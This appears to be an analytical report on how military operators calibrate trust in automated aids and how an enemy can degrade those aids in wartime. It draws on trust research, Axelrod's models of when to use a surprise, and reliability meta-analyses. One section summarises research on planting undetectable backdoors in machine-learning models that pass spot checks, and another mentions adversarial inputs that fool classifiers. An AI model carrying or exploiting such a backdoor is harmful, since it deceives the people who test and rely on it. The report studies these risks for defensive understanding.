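# Operator trust learned in peacetime and the sudden loss of an aid's accuracy under wartime attack

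## How operators learn to trust an aid, and what an attacker can change

Armed forces use automated aids to find, sort and rank what their sensors pick up, such as aircraft on a radar screen, vehicles in drone video or people near a border fence. A person decides whether to act on the results, or can at least overrule the aid. Air-defence crews have worked this way for decades. Headquarters now also use newer aids built on machine learning, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US commanders used them to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. People who work with an aid have to judge how far to rely on it, and they mostly go by how often it has been right before. That is sensible while conditions stay the same, but in war an opponent tries to change them.

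In an invented example, a crew of four in an air-defence post watch a radar picture, and an aid labels each track (a radar contact followed over time) as hostile or harmless. In the spring exercises it labelled 100 tracks, 20 of them flown by friendly pilots playing the enemy, and afterwards the exercise staff told the crew what each track had really been. The aid had labelled 95 tracks correctly, two hostile aircraft as harmless, and three harmless aircraft as hostile. On the first night of a war, the aid labels a new track harmless, and the crew have about a minute to accept the label or check it against flight plans, radio calls and the raw radar return.

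### The terms

In this report, an aid is an automated system that detects, classifies or recommends while a person makes the decision or can override the system. This includes the crew's classifier and software that marks possible vehicles in drone footage for an analyst, but not a missile that picks its own target with nobody able to stop it.

Reliability is the share of an aid's outputs that are correct in a stated set of conditions. The crew's aid is 95 per cent reliable in those exercises, against those pilots, but people tend to remember the number and forget the conditions. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, such as a bomber labelled as an airliner. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, such as an airliner labelled as a bomber. Two aids that are both 95 per cent reliable can split their errors between misses and false alarms very differently,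 which matters because a miss can lose an airbase and a false alarm can kill a planeload of passengers.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, gives the standard definition of trust as an attitude: the expectation that an aid will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. A watch officer trusts the classifier if she thinks well of it, and relies on it when she accepts its "harmless" without opening the flight plan. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an officer with six tracks and no time may rely on an aid she distrusts, and an operator who is very confident in his own judgement may work by hand even though he thinks the aid is decent.

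Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do in the current conditions. If a crew expects the aid to be right 95 times in 100, and it is, their trust is calibrated. If its accuracy drops to 60 in 100 tonight and they still expect 95, they overtrust it, although nothing about the crew has changed. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes calibrated trust from appropriate reliance, but notes that experimenters test both in largely the same way, by making a tool more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it. As a result, much of the evidence on "trust" is about reliance.

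Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is ignoring or switching off an aid that would still help. For example, a helicopter crew that silences a missile-warning receiver after a week of false alarms also loses the real warnings.

Complacency, a form of misuse, is checking an aid too little because it has usually been right. An example is a sentry who no longer looks at the camera feed because the motion detector has caught every intruder so far. The experiments that Lee and See review suggest that this comes from competing tasks rather than laziness. People missed failures of a highly reliable automatic system when they had several other jobs to do, but caught almost all of them when watching the system was their only job. Experienced pilots did no better than novices in the multi-task version, and making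 the faults rarer did not change the result. Lee and See also report an argument that looking only now and then may be the best policy if failures are rare and checking takes time away from other work. If so, a crew can settle on a reasonable rate of checking in peacetime that becomes far too low when failures suddenly increase in wartime.

Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing an event because the aid did not report it. Kahn and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A gunner who fires on a friendly helicopter because the aid labels it hostile makes an error of commission, and a watch officer who lets a drone through because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion, their term for the opposite failing, is rejecting an aid's output in favour of one's own judgment even when the aid is more likely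 to be right. Their example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### How the record builds up

The crew began forming their opinion of the aid from a course and a manual, before they saw it label anything. Lee and See report that operators who read a description of what an automatic system was for started with a high level of trust, before they had seen it perform. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three kinds: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). The crew's 95 out of 100 is evidence of performance only. A crew who know only that score have no way to guess which conditions would make the classifier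 less accurate, but if they also know that it relies heavily on transponder replies, they can work out how a false reply would affect it.

Operators then go through simulator runs and live exercises. After each one, the instructors replay the picture and reveal what every track was, so operators can see how often the aid's labels were right. This is possible because the exercise staff arranged the flying and know what each track was. In combat, operators find out late, only in part, or never.

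Militaries want this process to produce confidence. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two of them serving American officers, argue that bringing AI into training early will give operators confidence in it and that repetition will strengthen that trust. Their model is military aviation, where aircrew learn both to read their instruments and to believe them. They are aware of overtrust, so they want courses to teach a system's limits along with its capabilities, and they want forces to phase systems in slowly. But a course can teach only the limits that someone on the operators' own side knows. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, an experiment in which 32 air-force officers dealt with cyberattacks on an unmanned ground vehicle, starts from the observation that military operators normally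 learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

Training may still help here. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 comparable members of the public from nine countries. The researchers suspect that the cadets' training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The study was also a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, in conditions very different from those at a radar post under attack.

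Where operators lack their own experience of an aid, they rely on word of mouth, and a crew coming on shift inherits the opinion of the crew going off. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings once some had proved false, but gossip that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was cancelled this effect. A unit's shared opinion of an aid can therefore be better or worse than the aid's actual performance justifies.

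Trust in an aid can also reinforce itself, because people check a trusted aid less often and so catch fewer of its errors. Their trust can then keep rising despite occasional faults. High accuracy makes this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that people check an aid least when it performs well in peacetime.

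### What an enemy can do to the aid

An attacker can make an aid that relies on sensor data less accurate by interfering with that data, without breaking into the software. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998), written for the US Air Force, examines aids that combine data from many sensors into one picture of the threat. It uses a definition of information warfare that includes denying, corrupting or destroying the information an opponent depends on.

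Jamming denies the aid information by drowning the radar return or the data link in noise. False signals corrupt the information, as when a transmitter imitates a friendly identification reply or a cheap decoy gives the radar return of a bomber. Paint, netting or a false body over a truck can mislead cameras in the same way. If the aid is a machine-learning classifier, an enemy can also craft inputs that mislead it but would not fool a person. One strip of black electrical tape on a speed-limit sign made a self-driving car's vision system misread the sign. An aid can fail without any deception too, when the enemy flies lower, slower or in greater numbers than the designers planned for and nothing in the aid's data or rules fits.

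In each of these cases the aid may be working exactly as it did in the exercises, which is different from a fault as engineers usually think of it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, list three basic types of fault in a pilot's decision aid: poor advice, because the aid works by rules of thumb; hardware failure; and errors in software, databases, data communication or specifications. Although they illustrate the list with a single-seat attack mission that crosses the front line at low altitude, probably at night, through dense enemy defences, none of the three types is caused by the enemy.

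The cause of a failure matters because an enemy, unlike a blown circuit breaker, can choose when the aid fails, and has reasons to hide the best means of attack until war begins. Lee and See briefly cite work showing that sabotage affects people's trust differently from hardware or software failure, and suggest that some systems should help operators tell enemy action from undirected trouble. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, makes the engineering point that operational conditions can differ from those of the field tests, which weakens any assurance based on testing alone.

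### Kinds of fall

A fall in reliability can be gradual or sudden. Dust and wear dull a sensor over a season, and a crew who get regular feedback can see its score decline. A new jammer can cut the score from 95 to 60 between one shift and the next. Lee and See make a related distinction between acute failures, after which the automation returns to its old capability, and chronic failures, which last. During a sudden fall, a crew cannot know which kind of failure they are facing.

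An attack on the aid can be general or selective. Heavy jamming is general and spoils every track in the sector. A selective attack makes the aid wrong only in the cases the enemy chooses. Suppose that on the first night the invented crew again see 100 tracks, 20 of them hostile, and that the enemy has given ten of the hostile ones a false identity that the aid always labels harmless. Everything else goes as it did in the exercises.

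| | Exercises | First night |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks labelled hostile | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Harmless tracks labelled harmless | 77 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Overall reliability | 95% | 86% |

Overall reliability drops by nine points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the share of hostile aircraft that the aid misses rises from 10 per cent to 55. Nearly all the labels that the crew can easily confirm, those for airliners on their filed routes and friendly patrols, are as accurate as before, and each one they confirm gives them another reason to trust the aid.

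An attack can lower the aid's accuracy with or without visible signs. Jamming often fills the screen with clutter or makes the labels flicker, so anyone can see that something is wrong. When the attacker uses false identities, the labels look the same as they did before the attack.

A crew here would need what Lee and See call specificity in their trust. Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system and not to the whole. People can manage functional specificity in the laboratory, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those controllers were separate pieces of equipment, so the operators could direct their distrust at the faulty one. The invented crew have one classifier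 doing one job, and it is good on some tracks but useless on others that the enemy has chosen.

### Two errors

The crew can keep relying on an aid after it has become inaccurate. If they accept every label on the first night, they let 11 of the 20 hostile aircraft through as harmless.

Operators can also abandon an aid that still helps. Suppose they switch it off after the first raid and sort the tracks by hand, and at this pace correctly label 14 of 20 hostile aircraft and 61 of 80 harmless ones. That is five more attackers than the aid identified in the disguised raid, but they also label 19 harmless aircraft as hostile, compared with the aid's three. Whether they are better off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers look for a crossover point, the reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without it, but a single percentage would not show whether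 this crew did better without theirs.

Now suppose the enemy has only enough false identities for one night. On the second night the aid is back to 18 of 20 and 77 of 80, and the crew working by hand do worse on both counts. They cannot find this out, because the aid is switched off and nobody tells them what each track really was.

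## Theory: why a peacetime record says little about accuracy under attack

An exercise score is an estimate from a sample, and it applies only to the kinds of cases in that sample. The invented air-defence crew, whose aid labelled 95 of 100 exercise tracks correctly, have learned how it handles friendly pilots with ordinary transponders. The exercises included no aircraft disguised by an enemy, so the crew have learned nothing about how the aid handles those. This sampling problem is worse than usual because the enemy decides what goes into the sample, and often has good reason to keep the revealing cases out until a war.

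### Two reliabilities in one average

Suppose the enemy attacks a share q of the cases that an aid handles in wartime and leaves the rest alone. Then:

wartime reliability = (1 − q) × reliability on untouched cases + q × reliability on attacked cases

Exercises without a real attack estimate only the aid's reliability on tracks that are not attacked. On the crew's first night of war, q was 10 per cent and the aid's reliability on the attacked tracks was zero.

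In a less drastic attack, an aid might be right on 96 per cent of untouched cases and 20 per cent of attacked ones, with the enemy attacking 5 per cent of cases. Overall reliability is then 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 20, or 92.2 per cent, less than four points below the peacetime figure. But over 1,000 tracks, the aid makes 38 errors on the 950 untouched tracks and 40 on the 50 attacked ones, so a twentieth of the tracks produce more than half of the errors. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile and the enemy has disguised 50 of them, the aid misses about 42 hostile aircraft, compared with four at its peacetime accuracy.

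With more exercises of the same kind, the crew can estimate the aid's reliability on untouched cases more precisely, but they learn nothing more about q or about reliability under attack. If the aid scores 96 per cent, the margin of error is about four points either way on 100 exercise tracks and about 0.4 points on 10,000. If the enemy can attack up to a fifth of the cases, and the aid does no better on those than on the others, the exercise record is consistent with any wartime reliability from 76.8 to 96 per cent.

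Even this may overstate how much the exercises show, because it assumes that wartime cases untouched by the attack resemble exercise cases. A RAND report on electronic warfare for the US Air Force describes adversaries making their systems more complex and adaptable, and so harder for American aircraft to detect, identify or counter.

Engineers handle many sampling problems by finding out how often the condition missing from the sample occurs. If a camera works poorly in fog, they can look up how many foggy days the region has and test the camera in fog. They have no such record for q, which the enemy chooses. The enemy can also concentrate attacks on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, or where the crew check least.

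Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a program can score well on tests and still behave badly on chosen cases. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on customer records held back from training, and it scores well. Such spot checks are poor at finding errors on rare inputs. A dishonest company could exploit this by building in a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the secret get a loan approved by changing a few digits of the application.

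One of their constructions uses digital signatures, a cryptographic method for confirming who wrote a message. Without the secret key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the doctored and honest programs give different answers. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with the full code and training data cannot detect the backdoor. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

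This is an extreme case, and most of it does not carry over to a jammer or a decoy. The attacker in the proof trained the model, so the military equivalent is an enemy who has infiltrated a supplier. The point about spot checks applies much more widely, to any classifier whose weak spots seldom come up by chance, such as the vision system that misread a speed-limit sign because of a strip of tape.

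### Why an enemy would hold back

If enemies used their best methods as soon as they had them, engineers would study those attacks and the peacetime record would include them, so the sampling problem would mostly disappear. The argument therefore depends on whether it makes sense for an enemy to wait.

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) examines when a government should use a resource that can surprise an opponent, such as a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change in standard procedures. Using the resource risks giving it away. For example, a double agent who passes on one big lie may never be believed again. The owner therefore has to decide whether today's event is important enough, or whether to save the resource for something bigger that may never come.

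A note to the article describes a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on the first roll makes $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or better, which makes an average of $8.25. Waiting for a six loses an average of $3, because the waiting costs more than the prize. Axelrod proved that in this type of model the best policy is always to act on the first event whose stakes reach a certain threshold. In a broader class of models, the best policy need not take that form.

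During the Second World War, the British had to weigh each use of deciphered German messages against the chance that the Germans would change their ciphers. Axelrod's notes also mention a disputed example. One historian wrote that the British let the German air raid on Coventry succeed to avoid revealing that they were reading German ciphers, but two others denied it.

Military planners know this logic. The US armed forces use the term "wartime reserve modes" for ways of operating sensors, radios and countermeasures that work best if the opponent has never seen them, and that they could neutralise if they knew about them in advance. A force that keeps such modes should expect its enemies to have some too.

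Two of Axelrod's conclusions apply directly to people who depend on an aid. He argued that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. That fits the threshold rule, since most of what anyone has observed is the opponent's behaviour when the stakes were small and he was holding back. He also argued that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for surprise and deception. A side with better sensors has more regular patterns to rely on, so a patient enemy has more patterns to break.

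### A formula for waiting

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the earlier model to attacks on computer systems. Their main example of a resource is a zero-day exploit, a way of using a software flaw that the target does not yet know about. Their model has these parts:

- The stakes, s, are how much an attack would gain at the moment. The attacker knows today's stakes, and knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when they will occur.
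- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the resource. G(T) is the average gain when he does.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if he uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if he does not use it now.
- The discount factor, w, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. At w = 0.9 it is worth 90 per cent as much.

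Call the value of holding the resource V. In any year, the stakes reach the threshold with probability Pr(s ≥ T). If they do, the attacker gains G(T) and keeps a resource whose expected future value is wSV. If they do not, he gains nothing now and keeps one whose expected future value is wPV. So:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Moving the terms with V to one side gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

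In the denominator, the term 1 − wP is the loss from waiting, which comes from discounting and from the chance that the weakness disappears unused. The term with P − S is the extra risk from using the resource.

Axelrod and Iliev first let the roll of a fair die set the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Take P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9, and an attacker who waits for stakes of at least 3. The stakes reach that threshold in four years out of six, with an average gain of 4.5 in those years, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, which gives V = 5.77, the figure in their table. This is the best threshold for this resource, but a threshold of 2 is nearly as good, at 5.75. Attacking at every opportunity gives 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94.

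Persistence raises the best threshold. With S still at half of P, an attacker gains most by using a resource at once if it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year, and by waiting for a 4 if it is certain to last. Stealth lowers the best threshold. With P fixed at 0.8, it falls from 3 when S is 0.1 to 1 when using the resource puts it at no extra risk.

When a die roll sets the stakes, the attacker is not very patient. Even if the resource is certain to last while unused, the attacker uses it in half of all years. If real stakes looked like this, a decade of exercises and patrols would probably include several attacks.

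### When a few events matter far more than the rest

International stakes are more uneven than the rolls of an ordinary die, since most years bring minor incidents and a very few bring a war. Axelrod and Iliev suggest representing this by changing the faces of the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and they state that the best threshold rises as the stakes become more uneven. They give no worked values for that die, so the table below is an original calculation using their formula. It assumes a resource that lasts indefinitely if unused (P = 1) but does not survive a single use (S = 0), with w = 0.9.

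| Lowest stakes at which the attacker acts | Chance of acting in a given year | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 in 6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 5 in 6 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 4 in 6 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 3 in 6 | 17.0 |
| 16 | 2 in 6 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 1 in 6 | 21.3 |

Waiting for the 32 is worth about twice as much as using the resource immediately. An attacker who follows that policy waits six years on average and has about a one-in-six chance of going ten years without acting. The wait could be much longer for real wars, since major wars happen less than once every six years.

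A quiet peace is therefore weak evidence that the defender is safe. Suppose a staff officer thinks it equally likely that the enemy does or does not have a way to fool the aid. If an enemy who had one would certainly save it for war, ten quiet years are just as likely either way, and the officer should still think the odds are even. If such an enemy would have had a one in two chance of using it during those years, the probability that he has one falls from a half to a third. The record is evidence of safety only to the extent that an enemy who could fool the aid would have done so in peacetime. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about computer networks, calling it a mistake to judge one's own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate.

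Enemies can also fill the record with misleading cases. Before the British raid on the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the Royal Air Force routinely sent small groups of Mosquito bombers along the same route to Berlin. On the night of the raid, the Germans mistook eight Mosquitoes for the start of another attack on Berlin. The year before, the Germans had similarly misled British radar operators by building up their jamming gradually. The operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere, and German warships got through the English Channel.

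The Channel case does not fit the formula. Axelrod and Iliev assume that using a resource makes it less likely to work next time, but the Germans' early jamming made their later jamming more effective, because the operators had got used to interference. An enemy with a method like that should use it in small doses in peacetime. The method would leave traces in the record, but the operators would have learned to explain them away.

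### Reasons to attack early

The claim that enemies hold back is therefore conditional, and the conditions can fail in several ways.

Waiting makes less sense if the weakness may soon disappear. In the calculation with the uneven die, waiting for the 32 is best only if the resource has at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year unused. Below that, the attacker should act at 16, and below about two-thirds he should act at 8. At 10 per cent he should use the resource straight away. (These figures are also original calculations, with S still at zero.) An army that retrains its classifier every few months on new data may remove weaknesses it never knew about, which gives an enemy who has found one a reason to hurry.

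Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that persistence can be high for software. Over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. But that evidence is more than a decade old, and Axelrod and Iliev themselves argue that persistence falls as more people search for flaws. Nobody has published a comparable figure for weaknesses in military classifiers, and armed forces would be unlikely to release one.

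An attacker also has reason to use an attack early if it is hard to notice, because they can expect to repeat it. If the resource in the table had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each use, the best threshold would drop from 32 to 8. This is a problem for a simple version of the argument, because the attacks that should worry a crew most, the selective ones that leave every label looking normal, seem to be the kind an enemy could use early and often.

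Tricks that fool the aid may be less reusable than they look. A false identity that gets a bomber past the aid stays secret only until the bombs fall, because the crew then know that at least one label was wrong. An attacker also often has little to gain from using the trick in peacetime. Axelrod points out that stakes depend on both how important an event is and whether the resource is relevant to it, so a trick for tank battles is worth little in an air campaign. Making a radar aid label an intruder as an airliner may be worth something for a spy flight, but it is worth far more during an air raid.

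Stuxnet shows how an attacker can benefit from striking in peacetime. The computer worm entered the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and, by Axelrod and Iliev's account, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. It sped the machines up in short bursts, kept the change from showing on the control panel that operators relied on, and escaped detection for 17 months. The worm used four zero-day exploits, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy, and the stakes were already high for its makers because delaying Iran's programme mattered most before Iran could build a weapon. In the model, all three are reasons to use the worm soon.

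Enemies also have to find out whether their methods work. An untried jammer may fail when it is needed, which makes it less valuable than a proven one. If a live trial would let engineers fix any fault but might expose the method, then as a rough rule the trial is worth running when the chance of exposure is smaller than the chance that the untried method would fail. By that rule, a force whose new method is likely to fail should test it against the real aid, which gives the defender a chance to see it. The force can reduce the risk of exposure by practising against a captured or purchased copy, or against a third country that uses the same equipment.

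Enemies do reveal some methods in peacetime. Jamming of satellite navigation around the Baltic Sea, which governments in the region blame on Russia, gives their forces real interference to record and study. These recordings are better than nothing, but they are a biased sample. If the reasoning about thresholds is right, an enemy's peacetime methods will mostly be those he can lose without much harm: common methods, ones he expects to become obsolete, and ones he can repeat after the other side has noticed. If an aid copes well with this jamming, that is evidence it works against the methods the enemy values less.

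A government may also gain politically from showing what it can do. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage in peacetime and concealing it so that it still works in war. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could potentially duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes advantages in both concealing and demonstrating capabilities, using American programmes such as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as cases. Axelrod adds in his notes that, in a long peace, a government might use up a resource to influence what the other side invests in.

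These are good reasons to reveal a stealth bomber, which remains hard to detect after everyone has seen it. They are weaker reasons to reveal a trick that fools one classifier, because the defender can collect examples of the trick and retrain the aid, or tell crews to ignore its labels for that kind of track. Green and Long's second condition is therefore usually not met. An enemy might still claim, truthfully or not, that he can fool an aid, to make crews stop trusting it.

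Some attackers have no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev note that when the stakes are about the same every year, the best policy is to use a resource as soon and as long as possible. Their examples are criminals with stolen card numbers and terrorists who only want to cause harm. An armed group that attacks a border post every month may therefore give the soldiers there a fairly accurate picture of its methods. The argument that an attacker will save a surprise for wartime applies best to a state that expects a rare, very large war.

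### How much weight the model can bear

Axelrod and Iliev test their model on four cases, but the test is weak. The cases are Stuxnet, an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, everyday Chinese cyber espionage, and China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan. The Aramco attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Under the model, an attacker with so little stealth would normally do better to wait. Axelrod and Iliev explain the early use by saying that Iran presumably felt the stakes were high, since it wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. That may be true, but almost any attack fits the model if the analyst infers the stakes from the fact that the attack took place.

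Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that the rare-earth case goes against the model. China controlled 97 per cent of world rare-earth exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but used it to get back the captain of a fishing boat. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes. The case is mildly encouraging for a defender because it suggests that governments sometimes waste a surprise on a small quarrel.

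All four cases are also ones in which somebody acted. A state that has held back a working attack for 20 years leaves researchers nothing to study, so the cases cannot show how common restraint is. Support for the theory comes mainly from its logic and from armed forces' plans to keep some of their own methods in reserve.

Nobody can estimate the formula's parameters with much confidence either. Axelrod and Iliev leave that task to future research, and say that estimating the gains from an attack most needs a better method. An enemy planner would have to guess how quickly the other side will notice and respond, and the defender would have to guess what the planner had guessed. The formula is much more useful for working out whether a change makes the enemy more likely to wait or to act than for predicting the date of an attack.

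The model is also one-sided, because the target only notices or fails to notice, but more recent work adds a second player. In *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating conflict between an attacker and a defender on a computer network, the defender does not know how many zero-day exploits the attacker has and starts with only a probability for each possible number. The first use of an exploit adds it to the defender's list of known actions, and may then change how both sides play. In *When to Deceive* (2025), the defender holds the surprises instead. It has a few deceptions, such as fake servers that lure intruders, and must choose when to use them, because it can use each only once. In both models, a surprise still loses value once the other side has seen it, but each side also adjusts to what it thinks the other is holding back.

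The formula treats each year's stakes as independent of the last, which Axelrod and Iliev say may not suit very short intervals. On the second night of a war, for example, the stakes are almost certainly still high. A government that plans to start the war also knows the date, so it does not have to guess when the stakes will rise, and its method only has to survive until then. Both points make restraint in peacetime easier. The threshold logic still applies after war begins, however. An enemy may fight the first weeks with ordinary jamming and save a better method for the main offensive, so a crew whose aid has done well for a month of combat may still not have seen the worst.

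The model was built for software, and this matters most after the first surprise. A company can write a patch and send it to every customer, though even this can be slow. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of published flaws still had no patch a month later. To correct a military classifier, engineers may first need recordings of the attack, then new training data, then a way to get the update to units in the field. If that takes weeks, an enemy can keep using the method long after the crews know about it. In the model's terms, the method's stealth is then fairly high even though it is no longer secret, because stealth means only that a method still works after use. Quick repair lowers stealth, which gives the enemy more reason to save the method for a bigger occasion.

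## Experiments with steadily unreliable aids: when an aid is worse than none

Even if the invented air-defence crew knew exactly how inaccurate their aid had become under attack, they would still have to decide whether to keep using it. Psychologists have studied an easier version of this problem for decades, using aids with a constant error rate. Their best-known result is that an aid does more harm than good once it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time, but the evidence for that number is thin and comes from people who already knew that the aid made mistakes.

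### The 70 per cent figure

The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007). They collected experiments in which people did jobs such as watching gauges or searching for targets, with or without an aid that warned them when it detected something. They reported 20 studies, with 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. In *Separation Management*, a re-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) put the number of studies at 16.

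Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no clear difference. When a study tested several levels of reliability, they scored a level 2 if it was significantly better than one already scored 1, and −2 if it was significantly worse than one already scored −1. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero, where the aid makes no difference, at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

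Reliability also mattered more when people had a heavy workload, perhaps because busy people have little time to check the aid and so their results depend more on its accuracy.

Rein and colleagues list four conditions that a study had to meet:

- The participants could see all the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked.
- The experiment included people working without the aid.
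- The published details were enough to work out the aid's reliability.
- The participants had met the aid's errors in training, or the experimenters had at least told them that it was imperfect.

The fourth condition was meant to ensure that people's expectations were not wildly out of line with the aid's real performance. This is sensible for a designer who wants to know how well an aid will work once its users are familiar with it, but it excludes anyone in the position of the crew on the first night of a war, whose aid was right 95 times in 100 until that evening. The 0.70 figure applies to people whose expectations roughly match the aid's performance, and it may be much too low for people who are surprised by that performance.

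### The aviation agency's second look

The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether a program called Conflict Probe was accurate enough to put on air traffic controllers' main radar display. The program predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts.

Rein and colleagues kept nine of Wickens and Dixon's studies and added three. They dropped the others, mostly because those studies lacked a proper comparison with unaided people. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the five-step score with an effect size, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the spread of the scores. An effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. The line that best fitted the results was:

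effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This reaches zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier figure. But the estimate is very uncertain. Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times to see how far it depended on particular results, and the 95 per cent interval for the crossover point ran from 0.39 to 0.72. An aid that is right half the time could therefore be better or worse than none. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effect size.

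The individual results vary widely. People with a 67 per cent reliable aid did far better than people without one in an artificial visual search task (an effect of 3.23), while people with a 60 per cent reliable aid did far worse in a simulated flight task (an effect of −2.37). Only two of the 12 studies found negative effects, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover point.

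Workload may explain much of this scatter. In their table, people did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons where the aided job was their only job. One of those jobs was combat identification, with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. People did worse with the aid only in experiments where they had several jobs at once.

A later test is also evidence against a fixed threshold. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers use Conflict Probe in a simulator. Technical problems often made the aid less reliable than the researchers had planned, but it still helped the controllers somewhat when it appeared on the main radar display.

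The reliability figure depends on what the researchers count. Most pairs of aircraft never come close to each other, so Conflict Probe is right about them if it gives no alert. Rein and colleagues found that the program beat the 65 per cent mark if they counted all of these correct non-alerts, and fell short if they counted none. The invented crew's aid has the same problem. It scored 86 per cent on the first night, well above every published crossover point, but only 39 per cent if correctly labelled harmless tracks are not counted. A commander applying the 0.70 rule would keep the aid on the first score and switch it off on the second.

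### Drone pilots with a bad alarm

The clearest evidence that an aid can be worse than none comes from simulated drone flights. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots steer a drone to a series of targets, answer questions about what the camera showed, and look for camouflaged objects along the way. The pilots also had to watch gauges for system failures, and ten occurred. Some pilots had no alarm for these failures, some had a perfect one, and some had one that was 60 per cent reliable. In one version of the unreliable alarm, most errors were false alarms, and in the other, most were missed failures. The experimenters told pilots with an unreliable alarm that it was imperfect and which kind of mistake to expect.

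When the pilots were simply flying along, every group detected every failure. The differences appeared when a failure happened while they were busy examining something on camera:

| Alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |

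Eye-tracking helps to explain these results. Pilots who had learned to expect false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with about four seconds for pilots with a perfect alarm. They then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. In quiet periods, pilots who expected misses watched the gauges 19 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for unaided pilots, but they still detected fewer failures when they were busy. The groups were small and each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

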